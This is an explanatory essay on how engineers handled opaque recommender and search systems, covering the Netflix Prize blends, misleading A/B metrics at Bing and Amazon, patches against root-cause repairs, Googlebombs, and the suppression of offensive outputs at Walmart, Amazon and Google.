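| Entry | Error | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| One latent factor model | 0.8914 | 6.3% |
| That model blended with one other | 0.88 | 7.5% |
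| BellKor's 107-part blend, 2007 | 0.871 | 8.43% |
| Winning blend, 2009 | 0.8554 | 10.09% |

Two models supplied about three quarters of the final gain. The leading teams, by then merged as BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, did not achieve the rest until July 2009, with a blend of roughly 820 sets of predictions. Töscher and colleagues later found that 18 sets would have been enough to pass the 10 per cent improvement mark on the leaderboard, though 11 of those were already blends of other results. A rival team, The Ensemble, submitted its own large blend twenty minutes after the winners. The two entries tied to four decimal places on the secret ratings, so the prize went to the earlier one.

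Greg Linden, one of the engineers behind Amazon's recommender, felt "a little queasy" about the 107-part blend when he read BellKor's paper. He wrote in *bellkor ensemble for recommendations* (2007) that it was hard to understand why such a method worked. He expected it to overfit, matching accidents in the data as well as real patterns. He also thought the winning program might be poor at recommending films, because the teams had tuned it so closely to one data set and one metric.

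The final scores give a rough measure of the overfitting. The winning entry's error was 0.8554 on the leaderboard ratings and 0.8567 on the secret ones, a gap of 0.0013. Netflix's targets for the two sets already differed by 0.0009, because the secret ratings were slightly harder to predict. That leaves about 0.0004 for overfitting to the leaderboard, which is close to what Töscher and colleagues' estimates imply and very small compared with the total improvement of nearly 0.1. Nobody could explain the blend, but it did predict ratings that it hadn't been tuned to. However, those ratings came from the same customers and years as the rest of the data, so this result doesn't settle Linden's doubts about how useful the program would be to Netflix.

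### What the teams' accuracy left unexplained

One of the contest's discoveries shows why an explanation could matter even after the gain was certain. Pragmatic Theory noticed that the number of ratings a customer entered on a given day helped to predict those ratings. In *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, Koren (2009) added this count to a simple model that ignored which films suited which customers. The error fell from 0.9555 to 0.9278, making the model clearly more accurate than Cinematch even though it could not make personal recommendations.

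Koren's theory was that somebody who enters sixty ratings in one evening is mostly rating films they saw long ago. People who loved a popular film remember it and give it five stars, while people who found it dull have forgotten it and don't rate it. The film's average is therefore higher on such days, although nobody's taste has changed. A notoriously bad film gets a lower average on those days, because the people who hated it are the ones who remember it.

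Koren wrote that if the theory was right, the pattern was noise, and a company should separate it out when making recommendations. In the contest, predicting noise earned the same credit as predicting taste, so Koren didn't need to confirm the theory. He had not done so when the model went into the winning blend.

The teams also never worked out how to predict ratings for certain films. Len Bertoni, one of the leading contestants, told the New York Times that his program usually came within 0.8 stars on ordinary hits such as *Lethal Weapon*. It missed by an average of 1.2 stars on *Napoleon Dynamite*, an eccentric comedy from 2004. He had similar trouble with other films that divided audiences, including *Lost in Translation* and *Fahrenheit 9/11*.

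After the contest, the blogger and author Tom Slee downloaded the winning predictions to see whether anyone had solved the problem. In *Netflix Prize* (2009) he reported that the winners' error on *Napoleon Dynamite* was 1.1934, about as bad as Bertoni's and the highest for any film with more than 50,000 ratings. The teams had made much of their progress by allowing for habits such as a customer rating more generously on some days than on others. Because the overall score was an average over millions of ratings, it could pass the target even if predictions for the most puzzling films barely improved.

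### What Netflix used

Netflix received the source code for BellKor's 2007 entry and looked at its two strongest underlying algorithms, a latent factor model and a restricted Boltzmann machine (a type of small neural network). According to Amatriain, the contestants had built them for 100 million ratings, while Netflix had more than 5 billion, and neither algorithm could adapt as members added new ratings. Netflix's engineers fixed both problems and began using the two algorithms. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that in 2015 the company was still predicting ratings with algorithms from the contest.

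Netflix never used the full blend that won its $1 million prize. Its engineers evaluated some of the new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of putting them into production. Predicted star ratings also mattered less as the company moved from DVDs by post to streaming, where it could see what people watched, when they stopped and what they ignored.

Netflix never put its prize-winning program into use. Amatriain attributes this to the engineering effort required and a change in the company's business, not to the program being hard to understand. The two algorithms that Netflix kept were also hard to interpret. Netflix accepted unexplained models when they brought a large gain for reasonable effort, and turned down the prize-winning program because the gain was small and the effort large.

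### Higher numbers from a worse service

Bing's engineers once ran an experiment with a bug that gave users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. The main goals of Bing's senior managers included a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, and a team that launched every change that raised queries and revenue per user would have launched the bug.

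The reason was that people who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because these looked better beside bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which makes money until the customers go elsewhere.

To find a better metric, they took the first goal apart. Bing's share of searches is its own monthly queries divided by those of all search engines. Bing's own queries are the product of three numbers:

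queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test the company decides how many users go into each group, so the first number can't show which version is better. The third should usually go down when search improves, because people find what they need sooner, although it also goes down when they give up. That leaves sessions per user, which rises when satisfied people come back more often. Some invented monthly figures show how the three numbers can move in different directions:

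| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 1,000,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20 million |
| Poor results, at first | 1,000,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 22 million |
| Poor results, once people use Bing less | 1,000,000 | 8 | 2.2 | 17.6 million |

A short test would show only the rise from 20 to 22 million. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of the measure it used to judge experiments. It still counted revenue, but by 2016, according to Kohavi, teams had to raise it without exceeding an agreed average amount of screen space for advertisements.

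Sessions per user had its own drawback: it hardly ever moved. Kohavi reported that only 0.02 per cent of experiments improved it, or 2 in every 10,000. At the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about 250 apparent improvements in that many experiments. An engineer who launched every change that seemed to raise sessions per user would therefore nearly always be launching a fluke. Kohavi listed finding short-term measures that predict long-term value as an unsolved problem, and said that Bing revised its criterion every year.

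Amazon had a similar problem with no bug to draw attention to it. Commenting on the Bing paper, Linden recalled that pop-up advertisements had won A/B tests at Amazon because they raised revenue in the very short term. They stayed on the site for months, until staff could show that they were making customers less happy and costing the company money in the long run. Linden gave no dates or figures, so it is hard to say how large the damage was. The pop-ups worked as intended and tested well, so staff had less reason to question them than at Bing, where the search results were visibly terrible and someone was bound to ask why the numbers had gone up.

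A team can also find an easy way to improve a metric without making the results more useful. Kohavi imagined a manager who learns that 2 per cent of searches return no results and tells a team to reduce that figure. The team could do so by showing something for every search, however irrelevant. He gave a real example from March 2016, when he searched for "brochure paper" on Amazon's Prime Now service and got toilet paper.

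Kohavi said the most common bias among people who run experiments is "to accept good results and investigate bad results". People look for a fault when a falling metric puts their project in danger, but everyone involved has a reason to stop asking questions when the metric rises. Bing's bug and Amazon's pop-ups both produced good results, so people with this bias would not have investigated them.

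### Why engineers trusted tests more than their own judgement

The best defence of the practice is that engineers' explanations were often wrong. Kohavi and colleagues collected several figures on how often ideas succeed. At Microsoft, only a third of the ideas that teams tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. Google ran about 12,000 experiments in 2009, and about 10 per cent led to changes in the business. Netflix reportedly considered 90 per cent of what it tried to be wrong. Regis Hadiaris of Quicken Loans, an American mortgage lender, said that after five years of running tests he could guess the result correctly about 33 per cent of the time, roughly as often as if he had picked at random from better, worse and no different.

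Only the Microsoft figure is first-hand, and the four don't measure the same thing. For example, Google may have tested ten versions of one good idea and launched the best, which would count as a 10 per cent success rate. Even so, somebody could presumably have explained why each failed idea ought to work. If such explanations were wrong two times out of three at Microsoft, a company that launched only what its engineers could explain would have launched many changes that had no effect or did harm.

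Gomez-Uribe and Hunt show two lists of titles that Netflix's system offered as similar to the political drama *House of Cards*. People often prefer the list that includes the original British version because its titles seem more relevant, but the other list, which gives more weight to popularity, did better in an A/B test. They also print the top nine titles that each of two versions of a ranking algorithm chose for one of the two authors, who could not tell which list would suit him better.

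"Better" here means that members watched more or were more likely to keep their subscriptions. Someone who thinks a recommender should introduce people to things they would not have found on their own could still prefer the losing list. The test shows that intuition was a poor guide to what people would watch, but it doesn't show that intuition was wrong about which list was good.

The anthropologist Nick Seaver, who did fieldwork with developers of music recommenders in the United States, found that they often described their purpose as "hooking" people. In a 2019 article, he traced the rise of what he called captivation metrics, which measure whether users stay. For a developer with that purpose, a recommender that kept people listening had largely succeeded, and an explanation of why it worked would have been useful mainly for improving it.

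Netflix also wanted to keep its customers, but it required more than one good measure before accepting a result. Its tests usually ran for two to six months, long enough to catch some of the slow damage that Amazon missed. Its engineers also checked whether a gain made sense across several measures. In a clear success, members used the changed part of the site more, watched more overall and cancelled less often. If cancellations fell but viewing did not rise, the engineers suspected chance and repeated the test, and the gain usually disappeared. They still didn't know why one algorithm suited people better than another, but they wanted a plausible account of how the change had led to the result before they believed it.

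That gives some of the protection of a full explanation for fairly little effort, and it was probably enough for choosing between two ways of filling a row of film titles. It helps less when all the measures miss the same problem. Bing's queries and revenue rose together after the bug, and each seemed to confirm the other. More testing on the same two metrics would have made the engineers surer of the wrong answer. They settled on sessions per user only after working out why bad search results had raised both metrics.

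## Patches that corrected the output without finding the cause

When a result was plainly bad, the quickest remedy was often a patch, which engineers could apply without knowing the root cause. Suppose a film service finds that its predicted ratings for horror films are, on average, half a star too high. An engineer can correct the average that same afternoon by subtracting half a star from every horror prediction.

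A repair removes the root cause. If a few hundred fake accounts had given five stars to every horror film and many thrillers, deleting the accounts would correct the predictions for both genres. The patch would have missed the thrillers, which nobody had complained about. Suppression, such as putting horror films on a blocklist, would only stop customers from seeing the predictions.

The narrowest patch is a special-case rule for a named item or query, such as a rule that keeps the jazz recordings off the beekeeping book's list. A frontier lab can now do much the same by adding a line about one topic to a chatbot's standing instructions.

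Changing a weight affects every search. With weights of 5 for word match and 3 for links, the two pages in the earlier example scored 5.1 and 5.4, so the page with more links ranked first. Cutting the weight for links to 2 changes the scores to 4.9 and 4.6, which puts the other page first. But links now also count for less in searches where the page with more links was the right answer.

Engineers can also train a second model that takes the first model's prediction as an input and learns from past errors how much to add or subtract. One of the simplest such corrections is to subtract half a star from the predicted rating of every horror film.

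### The Harry Potter problem

If a recommender simply counts shared buyers, a bestseller can appear related to everything a shop sells. So many customers own a Harry Potter book that the recommender will show it beside cookery books, garden tools and bin bags. In RecSysWiki, *Harry Potter effect* means any recommender's bias towards generally popular items.

Different causes can produce the same odd recommendations, which makes the actual cause hard to identify. Music Machinery's *something is fishy with this recommender* (2009) reported that the British music shop HMV was recommending the rock band Kings of Leon beside Miley Cyrus, Led Zeppelin, Nirvana and 18 other artists. The band was third on HMV's bestseller list, so ordinary collaborative filtering might have produced these recommendations. The blogger suspected that HMV had reserved a slot for a band it wanted to promote, but had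 no hard evidence. One reader blamed sparse purchase data. Another, who had discussed recommenders with major retailers, said many of them asked to promote titles that earned them more. An engineer could have removed the band from most of the lists without knowing which explanation was right.

RecSysWiki's two remedies are to filter out very popular items or to give them less weight. A reader commenting on nkparimi's *The Harry Potter problem* (2010) argued for filtering, because everyone already knows about such books. The blogger replied that somebody browsing Harry Potter DVDs might well want one of the books. Popularity can also be a good guide to what people will choose. According to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, a list of the most popular recent rentals did better than a neural network when Amazon first tried one for recommending films on Prime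 Video.

Amazon's first recommender, BookMatcher, "leaned heavily toward bestsellers", Linden (2006) wrote in *Early Amazon*, and the company eventually replaced it with the item-to-item method. That method discounted popular items by dividing the number of customers who had bought both items in a pair by a figure that grew with each item's sales. Amazon's U.S. patent on the method, granted in 2001, also describes a rule against ballot stuffing. The rule counted a customer who bought 4,000 copies of one book as a single buyer, though a customer who bought one copy each of 4,000 different books still counted as a buyer of every one.

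Customers who buy a lot caused a flaw in Amazon's recommendation algorithm that the company took years to find. These customers are more likely than others to have bought any given item, X. The buyers of X therefore tend to buy more than the average customer, and are more likely to have bought a second item, Y, even if X and Y are unrelated. Amazon Science reports that the algorithm had underestimated how many of X's buyers would have bought Y anyway.

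The repair was to calculate that number from each buyer's own purchases. Brent Smith and Greg Linden published the formula in 2017, and a patent that Amazon filed in January 2009 describes the same approach (Smith, Whitman and Chanda (2012), in *System for detecting probabilistic associations between items*). Take one buyer of X who has made n other purchases, and let P be Y's share of all purchases in the shop. Each of the n purchases is something other than Y with probability 1 − P. All of them miss Y with probability (1 − P)^n, so the buyer has bought Y by chance with probability 1 − (1 − P)^n. Adding this up over everyone who bought X gives:

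joint buyers expected by chance = sum over buyers of X of [1 − (1 − P)^n]

Suppose Y makes up 1 per cent of all purchases, and X has 1,000 buyers, most of whom buy little:

| Buyers of X | Other purchases by each | Probability of having bought Y | Expected joint buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2 | 1 − 0.99² = 0.020 | 18 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634 | 63 |
| All 1,000 | | | 81 |

If all 1,000 shoppers had made only two other purchases each, chance would give about 20 joint buyers. The hundred heavy shoppers raise the figure to 81. An engineer who used the average of 11.8 purchases would get about 112, which is too high because a heavy shopper who buys Y more than once still counts as only one joint buyer.

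An invented example shows where the discount works and where it fails. Item Y has 100,000 buyers. Item Z is a niche item with 1,000 buyers and 0.01 per cent of purchases. Item W also has 1,000 buyers, all heavy shoppers with 100 other purchases each.

| Pair | Joint buyers | Cosine similarity | Expected by chance | Joint buyers beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 82 | 0.008 | 81 | 1 |
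| X and Z | 30 | 0.030 | 1 | 29 |
| W and Y | 634 | 0.063 | 634 | 0 |
| W and Z | 30 | 0.030 | 10 | 20 |

A raw count puts the bestseller Y at the top of both lists. The cosine measure corrects X's list by moving Z to the top, but it still ranks Y above Z on W's list, although all 634 joint buyers are there by chance. The measure adjusts for how many people bought each item, but not for how much else those people bought. It therefore worked as a patch, pushing bestsellers down on most lists without anyone having to know how much of the overlap came from heavy shoppers.

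According to Amazon Science, the company judged whether Y was related to X by checking whether buyers of X were more likely than the average customer to have bought Y. This formula differs from the cosine but has the same weakness. If the average customer has made two purchases, the formula puts the number of people expected to buy both X and Y by chance at 20 instead of 81, so about 60 accidental joint buyers look like evidence of a connection.

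Engineers still have to turn the corrected comparison into a score. A bestseller with 130 joint buyers where chance would give 81 is 49 above expectation, compared with 29 for Z, but it has only 1.6 times the expected number, compared with about 25 times for Z. Smith and colleagues base their score at least partly on the difference, which tends to favour popular items. The formula also treats every purchase as a random draw from the whole shop. Customers who shop only in December are more likely than others to own that December's bestseller, and the formula would still count some of this as a connection between products.

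Even so, Smith told Amazon Science that the repair brought "a large improvement to recommendations quality", though he gave no figure. The item-to-item method had been running for six years by 2003, and finding and correcting the flaw took several more. The discount had worked well enough for Amazon to build a successful recommender on it. It may also have delayed the repair, because once it had removed Harry Potter from most lists, fewer people had a reason to ask what was wrong with the other recommendations.

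### How patches pile up

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt for the later work created by building software quickly. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google applied it to machine learning in *Machine Learning: The High-Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (2014) and *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They argued that a learned system is quick to build but expensive to maintain, partly because changing one part has unplanned effects on others.

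The half-star patch for horror films shows how this can happen. Suppose one rating in five is for a horror film, and the model's other errors come to 0.9 stars by root mean squared error, the measure used in the Netflix Prize. The engineers then retrain the first model on better data, and its predictions for horror films improve.

| First model's horror predictions | With the patch | Overall error with the patch | Overall error without it |
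|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 too high (original) | correct | 0.900 | 0.927 |
| 0.2 too high (partly improved) | 0.3 too low | 0.910 | 0.904 |
| Correct (fully improved) | 0.5 too low | 0.927 | 0.900 |

At first the patch reduces the error. Once the first model no longer makes the mistake, the patch adds exactly as much error as it used to remove. A team that has forgotten about the patch may never discover this. It tests the improved model with the patch in place, sees the error rise from 0.900 to 0.927 and concludes that the old model was better.

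Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock", in which making one part more accurate makes the whole system worse. They warn that a correction cascade, a series of models that each correct the one before, can cause it. If another team adds a third model to adjust the patched horror predictions for teenagers, an engineer who wants to improve the first model has to retest and probably retrain the other two.

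They suggest building the correction into the first model. In the horror example, an engineer could add a signal that marks horror films, and the fitting program would give it a weight of about −0.5. After the data improved, retraining would move the weight back towards zero. This avoids the deadlock, though the engineer still doesn't know why the predictions were too high.

Patches also go wrong because of entanglement, in which a learned model mixes signals so that changing one alters the importance of the others. Sculley and colleagues sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a learned ranker gives clicks a weight of 2, and an engineer halves the click signal to remove some bad results. The next time the fitting program runs, it can set the weight to 4. Since 4 × 0.5 equals 2 × 1, every page gets its old score back and the bad results return. Engineers maintaining patches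 are more likely to run into entanglement by accident, but the BigChaos team exploited it on purpose when it let its individual models get worse to improve the blend.

A patch can also affect people its author doesn't know about. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Suppose the film service's newsletter team reads predicted ratings from a log file and features anything above 4 stars. After the half-star patch, horror films almost vanish from the newsletter, so the team adds half a star back. When someone later retrains the model and removes the original patch, the newsletter fills up with horror films. With access controls on the log, the engineer would have known whom to warn.

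Feedback loops are harder to trace because part of the loop runs through the users. After the patch, horror films appear lower on the page, and mostly devoted fans still seek them out. These fans give high ratings, the model learns to predict higher ones, and the half-star correction is no longer enough. Here the model influences its own training data. Sculley and colleagues consider it worse when two separate systems influence each other, such as one that chooses the products on a web page and another that chooses the reviews. A patch to the product system changes what people click, which changes the data for the review system, whose engineers may not know about the patch.

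Both papers rest on their writers' experience of running such systems at Google, and they give no figures for how often correction cascades occur or how much they cost. Their most dramatic example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. The loss shows how dangerous forgotten code can be, but it didn't involve a patch to a ranking system. The arithmetic in the horror example holds without any of this evidence, because a fixed correction to a changing model must eventually be wrong.

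### Googlebombs

Some engineers knew why they were getting a bad result but chose not to remove the cause. Google's search engine treated the words in a link as evidence about the page it led to. This is usually sensible, because people tend to describe a page accurately when they link to it. But it also let pranksters push President George W. Bush's official biography up the results for "miserable failure" by linking to it with those words. People called this kind of prank a Googlebomb.

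The trick worked best on odd phrases because few other pages competed for them. Moulton and Carattini (2007), in *A quick word about Googlebombs*, put the number of well-known cases at under a hundred and said the pranks had not been a high priority. Google acted because more and more people assumed that the results were Google's own opinion or that its staff had arranged them by hand. The two engineers worked on the fix in their "20% time", which Google set aside for side projects (Cutts, in *Algorithm to reduce Googlebomb impact*).

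Moulton and Carattini preferred an algorithm to a special-case rule for each phrase because it could handle many cases and languages at once. According to Cutts in *Detecting Googlebombs*, one program searched Google's whole index of the web for Googlebombs, and a second, which ran all the time, reduced the effect of those the first had found. A search for an affected phrase then usually returned articles about the prank instead of its target.

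Google's algorithm for detecting Googlebombs was partly a patch and partly a repair. Like a repair, it was based on a known cause and could handle pranks that nobody had reported. But Google still used link text to rank pages, so new Googlebombs could work until the algorithm detected them. Ignoring link text would have ended the pranks, but it would also have made the results worse for a vast number of ordinary searches.

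Google ran the detection program only five or six times in 2008 because, according to a company statement reproduced by Florist SEO Watch (2009), it needed a lot of computing power and true Googlebombs were rare. In early January 2009 the search analyst Danny Sullivan noted in *Bush* that the White House page was ranking for "failure" again. The White House had redirected the address of Bush's biography to the current president's page, so the links would soon lead to Barack Obama's page. By 23 January, three days after he took office, his page ranked first on Google for "failure" (Search Engine Land's *Obama Is “Failure” At Google & “Miserable Failure” At Yahoo*). The Los Angeles Times' *Bush administration hands off ‘failure’ Google bombs to Obama* (2009) reported that he ranked second on Yahoo for "miserable failure", behind Bush.

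Cutts said in reply to readers that Google had run the detection program in December and it had failed to flag "failure", so the long gaps between runs were only part of the problem. Sullivan asked why a phrase that the system had already defused should need detecting again. Cutts answered only in general terms that the links on the web and the way Google collects pages both change over time. The gaps did let the mistake last, since nobody corrected it until press coverage prompted Google to run the program again later in January, when it caught the phrase.

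Some readers of Cutts's post accused Google of acting within days to protect Obama after leaving Bush exposed for years. Cutts insisted that staff had changed nothing by hand and would have left the result alone if the program had missed it again. But Google chose when to run the program and ran it after a news story, which gave people a new reason to suspect the human interference that the fix was supposed to disprove.

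The algorithm also missed close variants. One reader reported that "white house failure" still brought up Obama's page, and in November 2009 Search Engine Roundtable found that the page ranked first for "who is the failure". The White House could have stopped each president from inheriting the problem by ending its redirect, as Sullivan had urged. That would have removed the cause of Obama's problem, but not the cause of Googlebombs in general.

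### When a patch was the right choice

Google's decision looks reasonable despite the relapses. The pranks affected fewer than a hundred well-known phrases and did little harm beyond embarrassment, and they came from a signal that improved most other searches. Engineers should patch a bad result and leave its cause in place when the cause does more good than the result does harm.

The Harry Potter problem needed fixing because it could distort the list for any product in the shop. Customers would not have complained about most of those lists, so engineers could not have corrected them one at a time. Amazon's discount was still a sensible first step, because waiting for the correct formula would have meant showing customers the same distorted lists for years.

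Sculley and colleagues write of technical debt that "not all debt is bad", but patches need continuing maintenance. How much work a patch takes depends largely on how often the underlying system changes. Suppose a patch takes a day to write and half a day to recheck whenever the model is retrained, while finding and fixing the root cause would take 20 days. If the company retrains the model every week, the rechecks alone take 26 days a year, more than the repair. If it retrains the model once a year, it would take 38 years for the patch to need as much work as the repair. The repair estimate is the least reliable part of any such calculation, because engineers can't know in advance how long finding the cause will take.

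A patch also makes sense as a stopgap when a result is doing harm and finding its cause may take weeks. The engineer should write down what the patch corrects and test the system with and without it after every retraining. In the horror example, testing without the patch would have shown at once that it was no longer needed. It is harder to keep the search for the cause going, since complaints usually stop when the output looks right and managers then have less reason to pay for the search.

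## Suppressing outputs that embarrassed the company

Suppression keeps people from seeing a bad result, or from recognizing what it is, but doesn't correct the result as a patch would. Companies often used it when a result had already reached the press and they had only hours to respond.

The narrowest way to suppress an embarrassing output is to remove just that one item, such as a suggested search. A company can also filter out a whole category, for instance by keeping every book marked "adult" off its bestseller lists, or switch off the feature that produced the output. Or it can keep showing the output but mix it with unrelated items so that customers don't notice why it is there.

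### Walmart's film recommendations

On 5 January 2006, shoppers viewing a box set of the *Planet of the Apes* television series on Walmart's website saw four films listed under "similar items". According to The Retail Bulletin's *Wal-Mart stops 'similar items' suggestions on its Web site*, the films were about Martin Luther King, the actress Dorothy Dandridge, the boxer Jack Johnson and the singer Tina Turner. All four were Black Americans, and comparing Black people to apes is an old racist insult.

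A blog called Firedoglake posted the page that afternoon, and another blog picked it up two minutes later. CorpWatch's *US* reported that Walmart learned of the problem when a journalist called to ask about it. The company removed the offensive combinations by 6:30 p.m. Eastern time and said it would shut down its entire film recommendation system overnight.

In its first statement, reproduced in UFCW's *WakeUpWalMart.com's statement on racist recommendations made on Wal-Mart website* (2006), Walmart described the system as "mapping seemingly random combinations of titles". It also gave a sensible reason for switching everything off, which was that staff could not check every possible combination of the site's thousands of films for others like this one.

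The next day, Carter Cast, the president of walmart.com, explained the cause. He said that a business manager who wanted to promote a DVD about King had grouped it with three other films about Black Americans. According to The St. Louis American, he also said that the manager had then put the package in an overly broad category, DVD boxed sets. A longer news report, copied on the blog *Walmart Sucks!!!*, says that Walmart's staff assigned films to groups by hand and that software then linked films in the same group. The boxed-set group had more than 260 titles. Cast thought the King films might have appeared beside *Planet of the Apes* for a year.

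The word "random" was therefore partly right. The four titles almost certainly appeared together because the manager had packaged them, and the software then placed the package beside boxed sets more or less at random. If the software had drawn four titles separately from a group of 260, the chance of getting these four beside a given boxed set would have been less than one in 180 million.

Cast's explanation fits the pairing that caused the outrage. It is less clear that it fits the others that Walmart and reporters mentioned.

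| Page a shopper looked at | What appeared beside it | Does the manager's mistake explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Planet of the Apes* boxed set | Four films about Black Americans | Yes |
| *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* | Films with African American themes | Only if Walmart also listed it as a boxed set |
| *Home Alone*, *The Powerpuff Girls* | Films with African American themes | Only if Walmart also listed them as boxed sets |
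| *Riding Giants*, a documentary about surfers | *Polar Express* and other fantasy films | No |

The surfing documentary had the same list of fantasy films beside it as the King film did. Moving the King package to a better category would not have removed the link between the surfing documentary and *Polar Express*, since neither is about Black Americans. A wider cause, such as staff routinely using categories that were too broad, would explain the whole table. Cast came close to treating the problem as a wider one when he said that Walmart would not bring back the recommendations until it had a new system, perhaps one more like Amazon's.

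*What planet are they from?* (2006), a discussion on the web forum MetaFilter, records how quickly the evidence disappeared. Somebody posted the link at 2:51 p.m. by the forum's clock. By 3:21 the linked page was recommending the comedies *Friends* and *Everybody Loves Raymond*, and the other comments confused a visitor who arrived two minutes later.

One commenter had checked the site in time to see that no other *Planet of the Apes* product had such films beside it, and concluded that somebody had done it on purpose. Cast's account offers an innocent explanation, since the other products may not have been boxed sets. Other commenters were sure that no person could have arranged the links on a site that size, but staff assigned the groups by hand. By the time Cast spoke, nobody outside Walmart could return to the page to test these theories.

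### Removing a suggested search

In March 2006 a customer who searched Amazon for "abortion" saw the question "Did you mean adoption?" above the results. A member of the Religious Coalition for Reproductive Choice, an American abortion rights organisation, complained by email, and Amazon removed the question.

Amazon's spokeswoman, Patty Smith, said that no human had decided to ask people who searched for "abortion" whether they meant "adoption". Her explanation, in NBC News' *Amazon changes how abortion queries handled*, was that the two words "are the same except for two keystrokes" and happen to be related. The spelling differs by the same two letters in either direction, but people who searched for "adoption" were not asked whether they meant "abortion".

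Smith said the difference arose because more customers went on to adoption-related searches after typing "abortion" than the other way round. As a harmless example, she pointed out that "plaque" brought up the question "Did you mean plague?", but "plague" did not bring up "plaque".

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the program suggests a word if it differs from the search term by no more than two letters and at least 2 per cent of customers search for it next. If 300 of 10,000 people who search for "abortion" then search for "adoption" (3 per cent), the prompt appears. If only 100 of 10,000 go from "adoption" to "abortion" (1 per cent), it doesn't. The program applies the same rule to both words, but the prompt still looks like advice to women considering an abortion.

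Smith's account is plausible, but it doesn't explain why customers made the second search. Some may have been considering both options, others may have been students writing essays, and others may have clicked on the prompt. If Amazon counted those clicks as searches, they helped keep the prompt on the page.

Amazon removed the line that drew the complaint but did not change the underlying data. The same bias remained under a separate, less conspicuous heading, "related searches", where a search for "abortion" still brought up "adoption" and "pro-life" but a search for "adoption" did not bring up "abortion".

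The Reverend James Lewis, a spokesman for the coalition, said that the prompt "represented an editorial position". Diogenes (2006), in *Altered Algorithms for Choice*, a column on a Catholic website, replied that the computer had only detected a correlation. The blogger at Battelle Media agreed that Amazon had not meant to take a position, but pointed out that disabling the prompt was itself an editorial decision. Keeping it would also have been an editorial decision, because once someone at Amazon had read the complaint, the company had to choose and could no longer attribute the result to the program.

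Search companies faced the same choice with autocomplete, which guesses the rest of a query as the user types. In a simple version, the program finds popular past queries that start with the same letters, and a blocklist removes forbidden phrases before the user sees them. Blocking only the exact phrase "are Jews evil" lets through "are all Jews evil". Blocking everything that starts with "are Jews" also removes harmless questions about Jewish history. Neither blocklist changes the search results, so anyone who types the whole phrase gets the same pages as before.

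In December 2016, Google's autocomplete was suggesting the search "are Jews evil". Google removed the suggestion after the journalist Carole Cadwalladr wrote about it in the Observer. A week later, reporters found that the white supremacist site Stormfront ranked first for a question about whether the Holocaust happened. According to Fortune (2016), a spokesperson said that Google did not remove content from its results except in very limited cases, such as illegal material. Google was thus willing to edit its search suggestions by hand, but generally not its search results.

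After press reports about searches related to suicide, Amazon took down a how-to book and some rope nooses. When Gizmodo then searched for nooses on the American site, the search box still suggested suicide-related phrases, and choosing one brought up a page of ropes. Removing the products had not changed the suggestions, which came from a separate program. Amazon said it would remove those suggestions as well.

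### Google and the neutrality defence

In March 2004 a reporter told Google's spokesman David Krane that the first of more than 1.72 million results for "Jew" was an antisemitic site called Jew Watch. Krane was surprised, according to Jewish Journal's *Googling Anti-Semitism* (2004). He explained that the ranking depended on how many pages linked to a site and how prominent those pages were. He said Google would not move the site down by hand, but promised to alert the engineers, who might refine the algorithm.

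The site had ranked first, with interruptions, since 2001, and few people had commented on it. Now a petition called for its removal, and the Anti-Defamation League and Senator Chuck Schumer pressed Google to act. Krane told reporters that "the objectivity of our ranking function prevents us from making any changes" (quoted in Snopes).

A company using a neutrality defence argues that an algorithm produced the result without reference to anyone's opinions, so the result is not the company's view. It adds that changing the result by hand would replace a neutral ranking with a biased one.

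Google left Jew Watch where it was in the results and added a notice above them, headed "Offensive Search Results". In a later version, quoted in The Independent's *Google explains racist, anti-Semitic search results* (2009), Google attributed anomalies that "cannot be predicted" to "subtleties of language". Google wrote that one reason was that people often use the word "Jew" in an antisemitic context. According to the fuller theory in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020), other writers tend to prefer "Jewish" or "Jewish people", so antisemitic pages make up an unusually large share of the pages that use "Jew".

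Google may well have been unable to predict the result in 2001. By 2009, however, it had known about the result for five years and gave a reason for it in the same notice. The claim that nobody could have foreseen the result no longer explained why the company had left it there.

Google's method assumes that people link to pages they value. An outside researcher, Bar-Ilan (2006), tested this assumption in *Web links and search engine ranking* by reading the links that pointed to Jew Watch and to Wikipedia's article on the word "Jew" in July 2004. She found that most of the links came from blogs and discussions, and that very few expressed appreciation of either page. A newspaper column that linked to Jew Watch to condemn it could therefore raise its ranking. However, she collected the links after months of publicity, and they may differ from the ones that first put the site at the top of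 the results.

By then the ranking was also no longer a neutral measure. A blogger, Daniel Sieradski, organised a Googlebomb, asking people to link the word "Jew" to the Wikipedia article, and neo-Nazi sites answered with links to Jew Watch. Google refused to choose between the two pages, which left the outcome to whichever side could organise more links. The Wikipedia article overtook Jew Watch within weeks, partly because Jew Watch's hosting company had shut it down for nearly a week, and Jew Watch dropped out of the results (J. Weekly). By May 2005 Jew Watch was back at the top, according to haGalil's *Holocaust-Leugnung im Internet* (2005).

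In *The Google Dilemma*, Grimmelmann (2009) objects more generally that Google's programmers had chosen the criteria that ranked Jew Watch first and could have chosen others, even though they had not told the computer to put it there. They constantly changed those criteria to make results more useful, so the ranking already reflected their preferences and their idea of what users wanted.

Google defended itself differently in another case Grimmelmann describes. In 2002 an Oklahoma web company called Search King fell overnight from 8 to 4 on Google's ten-point scale of page importance. It sued, claiming that somebody at Google had changed the score. Some observers said that Search King had been running a link farm, in which clients link to each other to raise their rankings. Google's lawyers argued, in Grimmelmann's paraphrase, that if Google had adjusted the score by hand, it would have had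 a good reason. They did not attribute the drop to Google's computers. The court ruled for Google in 2003, holding that its rankings were protected speech.

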